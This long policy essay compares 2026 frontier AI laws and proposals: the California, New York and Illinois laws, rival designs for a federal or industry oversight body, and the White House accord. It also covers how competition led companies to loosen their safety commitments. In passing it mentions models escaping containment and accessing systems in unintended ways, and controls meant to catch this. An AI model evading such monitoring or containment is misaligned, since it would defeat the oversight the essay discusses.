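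These laws are still better than no law. Before SB 53, California could not have fined Ash either, and Birch might have published nothing. Now customers, journalists and courts can compare the two texts. The problem would shrink if regulators could reject an inadequate framework, or if legislators set a few minimum terms, such as an internal auditor and a fixed period for outside testing. Either change would move some content from the company's framework to a common standard.

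### Small fines and few cases

Even Ash might not worry much about California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. At its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The fine is also small for the smallest companies that the state laws cover. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about $4.1 million. Skipping a promised month of testing would therefore save it about four times the maximum fine.

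Of the four regimes, only the EU's has penalties that would trouble a large developer by themselves. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be almost $2 billion. Under the others, a prosecutor might count several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

A company that writes its own framework can benefit from unclear wording, as an early dispute under SB 53 illustrates. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its operators' wishes. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for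 long periods.

There is little evidence yet about how any of these laws works when enforced. No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymous, so readers may not learn which companies reported them. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the European Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

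### Regulating the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than models. The rules would cover companies based on a feature of the business, such as spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train a particular model.

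One reason is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers find more efficient methods, and a model can perform better by using more computing power on each answer. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter have a related concern. They wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the EU threshold within a few years.

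A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. If a company trained its best model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the company has no frontier model under the state laws, whatever that model can do. A company with one model above 10²⁶ operations must write a framework, but the framework has to cover only its models above that threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. Poor security, badly supervised internal use and pressure on safety staff can all cause harm before there is a product to test. It makes sense to regulate these practices across the whole company, much as bank supervisors examine how a bank manages risk without approving every loan.

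The state laws already combine the two approaches, since they apply only to companies that have trained a large model and base the heavier duties on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's amendment adopted this test in place of a definition based on computing power. Revenue is a poor choice, however, because a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell could train a very capable model without having to write a framework. When it released the model, it would have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's supported languages and intended uses.

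Covering companies based on their spending would close that gap, but it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Lawmakers could cover companies that meet either condition, but the law would then again cover some of the small firms Sacks worries about. Whichever companies the law covers, someone still has to test individual models, because a well-run company can produce a dangerous one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions, which gives the state an early chance to reconsider them.

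### Floor or ceiling

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Pritzker wanted Congress to pass a similar law but told reporters it had been "unwilling", according to the Daily Herald.

Congress could still replace the state laws. A federal law can set either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against imposing a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal safety standard to replace them. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

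Companies reasonably fear having to satisfy fifty different laws, and Californian legislators don't answer to people in Texas. California and Illinois apply similar reasoning to their own cities, which they bar from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks. But so far the three state laws on frontier AI barely conflict. A company can satisfy all of them by writing one detailed framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. The case for a federal ceiling on state laws will be stronger if states start to require different safeguards.

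The leading federal bill in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) then explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Both would also require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves.

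The draft would also make it hard to stop a release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft didn't mention the harm of failing to block it. States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never set safety standards of its own. The draft did have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

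Some of the angriest critics of the draft want AI regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said it made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation and that the draft didn't include everything it hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept. That inference is fair, because a draft from a company known for its concern about safety can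 make anything stronger look extreme.

Amodei answered on X on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said he had not read the text, his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and the preemption language was too broad. He insisted that the company's position had not changed. In a Chinese translation of the whole post, in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), he promises that Anthropic will support mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the other measures in his November essay. He also wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor.

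The word "mainly" leaves it unclear which state rules he would still let Congress override. The answer matters for Illinois, because a federal law that copied California's and barred stricter state rules would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one began.

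## Proposals for a single body to set the standard

If Congress overrode the state laws, someone would have to write the standard that replaced them. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a body to write it. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, all three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before the public could use them and the United States to set the terms, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

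Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wants the industry to fund a body like FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Sam Altman wants an international forum, which Axios compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI has also published a plan for American law, built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models. Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, would let several private regulators compete.

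| Design | Who writes the standard | Who pays | When review happens | Can it stop a release? | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | The government, though private evaluators may do the testing | Not settled | Before release, compulsory from the start | Yes, and it can reverse one | Under Anthropic's October draft bill, a federal court has to approve any block first |
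| OpenAI's federal evaluator | CAISI, working with developers | Taxpayers, with developers paying for annual audits | Before release, compulsory once CAISI is ready | No | Nobody, since the company decides |
| Hassabis's industry body | The body, under a board with an independent majority | Frontier developers | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Only once review is compulsory | The SEC and then the courts, if it copies FINRA |
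| Ball's competing regulators | Each private body, under a government licence | Probably the developers they certify | Regular audits of the company | No, but a developer can lose legal protection | Not settled, though a developer can try another body |
| Altman's international forum | The forum, led by the United States | Not settled | Not settled | It could cut off access to models and markets | Not settled |

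Appeals have had the least attention, although a company with a blocked model would want someone to reconsider the decision within days.

### An agency that can block a model

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if companies design them badly. In June he and Anthropic proposed that a qualified outsider test every model above a computing threshold for the four catastrophic risks, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. The outsider could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic also wanted fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations. Such fines would cost a large developer far more than the $1 million that California can charge.

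The main reason to want the power to block a model's release is that punishment after an epidemic comes too late to prevent it, and a published warning doesn't keep a dangerous model off the market. Of the five designs, only Amodei's clearly gives the government this power from the start.

Amodei accepts that rules can come too early. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only made companies disclose what they were doing. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but most of his evidence concerns cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He writes only that the risks from biology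 "may soon follow" and that those from loss of control "may not be far behind". The case for a power to block models is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for the other risks. Still, it would be reckless to wait for equally clear evidence about an epidemic.

The main objection is about who would hold the power. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rejects people because they once worked at a leading company will struggle to find testers who understand frontier models.

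Amodei's agency might also use its power to stop releases unfairly. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no rules or protocol to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. People who fear political interference could cite this episode against the agency, but it also shows that the government can already stop a release. Amodei's proposed law would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, because it would limit the power to four named risks and protect companies against favouritism.

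Power over releases does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's five principles for legislation, set out in November, partly fill this gap because they include embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may take over the work of improving itself. An embedded evaluator could see an internal model months before an aviation-style inspector would.

### A review with no power to block

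OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, also supports compulsory testing before release, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had skipped evaluation. OpenAI would base the other duties on the California, New York and Illinois laws, and then have Congress override state laws on the same risks.

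This design is attractive after the events of June because no official could keep a product from the public out of dislike for its maker. CAISI's advice might still influence companies without a veto. If a company released a model against published advice and the model then hurt someone, the company would find it hard to plead ignorance, and OpenAI says the law should not give developers blanket protection from liability. CAISI could also start work before anyone agreed on exactly how much risk is too much.

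Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the plan. Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. In practice, CAISI would be a well-funded red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and the company would have to disclose CAISI's findings. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit prevents them.

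OpenAI also wants a legal time limit on each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the evaluation requirement would therefore be weakest when the agency was busiest.

Suppose CAISI has three teams, and each review takes a team the full 30 days the law allows. CAISI could review 36 models a year if companies spaced their submissions evenly. But if five companies submit models in the same week, two of the models will be released without review. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when others do. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes. In this example, 30 extra days would be enough to review the other two models.

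More money would help CAISI less than one might expect. Khan estimates that a House bill drafted by Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year. Running tests is fairly cheap, but CAISI would have to compete for scarce experts with the companies it was testing, and build computing facilities for classified work.

Khan also worries that Congress could cancel the state laws as soon as it passed a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control or automated AI research. CAISI would also have to define terms such as "severe risk", which OpenAI leaves undefined. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Until the federal system worked, developers could face weaker rules than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping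 the state laws in force until CAISI had completed a certain number of evaluations.

### A body the industry pays for

Under the plan Hassabis published on 14 July, frontier developers would fund a standards body that tested their models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Most of its board would be independent experts, with the rest drawn from industry, government and the open-source community. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models, would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

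This plan's main advantage is that it might happen. Kahn reported support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and polite approval from Altman and Elon Musk. Even Sacks, who later dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Industry money could also help with the staffing problem Khan describes. If five companies split a budget of $100 million, each would pay $20 million, about three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The body could therefore offer salaries close to those at the companies, and it wouldn't have to wait for Congress to fund it.

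The weakness of Hassabis's proposal is that review is voluntary at first, so a careless company can stay out and gain on those that take part. It would gain little if the others shared their models while they were preparing to launch anyway, but then the review might find problems too late for developers to fix them comfortably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing. Hassabis gives a condition for making testing compulsory but no date, and companies that prefer voluntary review could keep disputing whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI's plan has the same problem, because someone has to decide when CAISI is ready.

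Industry funding is another difficulty. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank, compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies in 2008, which took payment from the firms whose bonds they rated. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy don't think an independent majority on the board is enough, since outside members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

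They would instead separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one body:

- Defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", with no money from AI companies.
- Building shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for.
- Evaluating the models, which institutions with a record of serving the public would do.

This separation addresses the industry's incentive to write itself a standard that is easy to meet. But it may not be enough, because the companies have much of the expertise needed to write the definitions. Khan raises the same concern about CAISI, which would develop its tests with developers and use measurements they supply. Even a neutral law would in effect be an industry rule if it depended on an industry benchmark. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent people validate them, and leaving the final wording to a public body.

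Money doesn't guarantee access either, because companies now decide release by release what outside testers may see, usually under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want each company to promise several years of funding and access together, including access to unreleased models, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. But an organisation with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise deciding how to handle classified findings before any appear. The public might see a rating, the company might see the detailed findings, and only people with security clearance might see the findings about the most dangerous capabilities.

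They also advise certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on a single test. Models change too often for one test to stay valid, and the science of testing them isn't settled. A body that followed this advice would probably be better than the one Hassabis described, but he wanted his working by the end of the year. Arranging neutral funding, secure facilities, seats for allied governments and a new profession of evaluators would take longer.

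### Regulators that compete

Under Ball's 2025 plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm that people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private bodies would audit the developers they certified, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Amodei mentions a similar approach, "regulatory markets", as one way to organise the testing in his plan.

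Competition among standards bodies protects against any one body's mistakes. If the only body adopts a bad test, every developer has to take it, whereas several bodies can try different tests and copy the better ones. Ball's plan would therefore keep the experimentation that defenders of company frameworks value, while having outside bodies write the standards. It also gives developers a reason to join without forcing them to.

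But a developer can choose the most lenient body, and the commission can stop this only if it understands the tests well enough to tell which bodies are lenient. Removing liability also gives firms less reason to be careful. In the two-firm example, liability deters carelessness only if an accident costs a firm more than 750. Suppose that certified firms pay nothing after an accident, and that a firm loses its certificate if its regulator catches it cutting corners.

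If the regulators catch every careless firm, an accident cost of 600 is enough to deter carelessness, because a careful firm pays nothing while a careless one faces the full 5% chance of paying. If they catch only half, the cost has to exceed 1,200. In this example, certification works better than ordinary liability only if regulators catch more than four in five careless firms. Ball's exception for recklessness would help, because after an accident a court could re-examine a firm that its regulator had passed. His protection also covers less than the example assumes, since it applies only to misuse by others. Even so, the plan needs very good inspection, and competing regulators may have little reason to provide it.

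### Reaching other countries

All four plans are mainly American. Hassabis's plan would cover foreign developers that want American users, but Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without selling it to anyone.

Altman's forum, which he proposed in the *Financial Times*, is meant to reach further. According to Axios, it would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to get countries and companies to comply. Rules that cover only some of them can't keep out an epidemic that starts with a foreign model, and they put careful companies at a disadvantage to rivals outside the rules. Other governments also want access to the best models, as Britain showed when it began studying the effects of losing it.

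This pressure is weakest on the countries whose cooperation matters most. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A country with its own model of that quality loses little by staying outside the forum. Allies might hesitate too. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards. A forum led by the US government would face similar suspicion, especially after the United States restricted foreign access to Fable 5. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserving seats for allied governments, but this would help only if those governments could sometimes outvote the United States.

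### What Washington has set up

While these proposals circulated, the Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in early June invited companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattack. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

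In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the review was truly voluntary. The administration completed the framework in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so the public still could not tell.

Hess had reason to doubt the word "voluntary." After the government froze Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Axios reported that the public release followed negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. A company that knows the government can stop its exports overnight may not feel free to decline a review. In practice, the administration had some of the power Amodei wants to give an agency, but without published criteria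 for using it.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the companies' pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a continuation of self-regulation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the pledge's four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

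Under the accord, each company monitors its own models, hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. None of the four layers has one company inspect another. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". "Police yourselves", the description in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), is more accurate.

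In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a path toward a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. How far the accord moves toward such a standard depends partly on the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up to carry it out, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

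The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks and planned a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Without a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting it, a company can't be sure what would count as delay.

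### Whose minimum standards?

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

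The accord will create a common standard, though a voluntary one, if the January standards are a single text that all six companies have to adopt, but it will produce six more company documents if each company writes its own.

The published terms strongly suggest that the six companies would each write a separate document. The White House presented the list as what each company had committed to, called the standards "internal", and left the review to a committee of each company's board. It assigned nobody to draft a shared text or decide whether one company's minimum was too low. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also describes the standards as each company's standards for its own controls. The commitments allow the companies to agree on a single text but don't require it.

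Companies could set very different minimums. Faisal writes that the controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas" and prevent them from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. One company's minimum might be to shut a model down within seconds of any unauthorised connection, while another's might be to have staff read the logs once a week. Both would meet the January deadline, but only the first would have much chance of stopping an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

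The accord is therefore closer to the Seoul commitments than to any of the five designs. Governments and companies agreed on the topics, and each company decides the details. The accord improves on Seoul by adding outside auditors. Meta, which declined to sign the European code, has promised to hire one. SpaceX has promised the same, although xAI had earlier dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Both would have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and Faisal found no clear penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

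### Hassabis's plan after July

Hassabis's proposal moved quickly at first. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Under that plan, the SEC would have supervised the new body. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had received the proposal. The SEC has experience supervising self-regulatory organisations for securities firms, but not with AI models that might help someone make a pathogen. Making AI developers join such a body would probably also require a new law.

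In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might still permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. But neither the accord nor the December deadlines created one. With less than a month left in the year, Hassabis's target date no longer looked achievable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could serve as the base for such a body. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the six companies through the Forum. This gives the companies a place to compare their January standards and, if they wish, write a shared one. The Forum could produce a shared standard faster than a new organisation because it already has staff and working relationships with leading developers.

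The Forum would need large changes to do what Hassabis proposed. It is an association of the companies it would have to judge, whereas he wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats. It would also need guaranteed access to unreleased models and a government supervisor able to reject a weak standard. Its membership differs from the accord's, since Microsoft helped to found the Forum but did not sign the accord. Rivals who agree on safety rules in private may also worry about antitrust law, which is one reason OpenAI's blueprint asks the government for "legal certainty" when developers collaborate on safety. Clayton's task force could address all of this before its 120 days run out, but so far it has made the Forum a channel for messages, with no authority over its members.

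## Does competition make companies weaken their safety rules?

The case for a common standard assumes that companies cut back on safety because their rivals won't wait for them. Bores illustrates this pressure with two imaginary companies, and the mathematical models assume it exists. To test that assumption, we need to look at how real companies have changed their rules and whether rivals were the reason. Anthropic is the best place to start because it openly cites competition as a reason for rewriting its policy.

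### A wider and wider exception

Anthropic's policy always included an exception under which the company could loosen its restrictions if a rival behaved recklessly. Williams and Freund write that in the first version, from September 2023, this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it.

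Version 2, from October 2024, required much less. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

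Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception largely unnecessary. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping the existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights.

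Suppose a rival is about to finish a model that could replace its whole research staff, and a foreign intelligence service could easily steal the weights. If Anthropic had a similar model and similarly weak security, the first version of its safety framework would have required it to wait unless the rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 would have let it go ahead after admitting the danger and lobbying for regulation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that everyone have better security but doesn't promise to wait until its own security improves.

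Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might weaken if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also point out that the change didn't remove any existing protection. It weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, which would have been the most expensive to keep.

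Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", but that it considers it likely and is preparing for it. So Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

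### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic still had them in version 3.4, from July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
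| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does | One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything |

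"Highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Below that level, neither promise to delay applies.

The table omits the situation that people worried about a race usually have in mind, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

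The commitments are also hard to apply, because Anthropic admits it often won't know which situation it is in. An outside body that inspected every company could supply this information, which would make one company's promise to be as careful as the others worth more. This is a practical argument for common inspection, even if each company keeps its own framework.

### Is the race a coordination problem?

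In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes that some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the leaders and would see a pause by Anthropic as a chance to catch up rather than a warning.

This behaviour fits the two-firm game well, because a firm in that game also gains when only its rival is careful. The game would describe these companies poorly only if some of them preferred to race even when all the others were willing to stop, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger. Knowing that its rivals would stop would not persuade such a company to slow down, but a law could force it to. Karnofsky's view is therefore a stronger argument against relying on voluntary cooperation than against a binding standard.

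Karnofsky also gives competition a smaller role than the policy does. He had wanted the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old commitments were badly designed. But rivals were still essential to his reasoning. He concedes that slowing down to meet the old security goals might have been right if the rest of the industry had done the same.

Other Anthropic leaders put more weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. These statements are imperfect evidence, because a company that breaks a promise has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors. They are more believable because Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted the change in July 2024.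 They argued that companies would drop such policies when they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

Even a company with no rivals loses revenue when it delays a product, although it doesn't lose its place in the market. A monopolist could therefore also have a financial reason to weaken its safety rules. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead could eventually help distinguish this motive from competitive pressure. If Anthropic had a comfortable lead and still refused to slow down, it could not convincingly blame competition.

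### The charge of broken promises

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that reporting high risk would alarm the public much less than pausing would. But they had never thought a pause likely. They decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour, and they valued the new risk reports and public goals.

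They also argued that if no company can solve the problem alone, as Anthropic says, it should push harder for regulation. They said it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither promise would slow development much, so competition doesn't explain very well why Anthropic didn't make them.

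Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before having to act on it, but argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

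Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed revisions and had an exception for rivals. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Habryka himself thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise.

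Mowshowitz also points out that under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had already reached a dangerous threshold or was about to, whereas under version 3 Anthropic can be the first to cross it. The defence doesn't answer this point. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead applies only to models past the automated-research threshold, and only if the lead is significant.

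The broken promise matters for the race because careful companies need some confidence that others will be careful too. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to lower their own commitments. There was little sign of this in the first few months. Google published a new framework in April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged it better overall than the previous one but found its section on governance thin. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its existing Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

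### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

Both frameworks already allowed for rivals' behaviour. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew criticism. OpenAI set four conditions for such a change: it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

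Google takes rivals into account in its ordinary release decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them among the factors that determine whether a risk is acceptable. If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also judge the security of a model's weights adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

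| Company | What rivals have to do | What the company may then do | Does it promise to tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Reach a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Yes, and it would lobby for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Nothing | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Yes, in a risk report, if it relies on this argument while the industry's risk is high |
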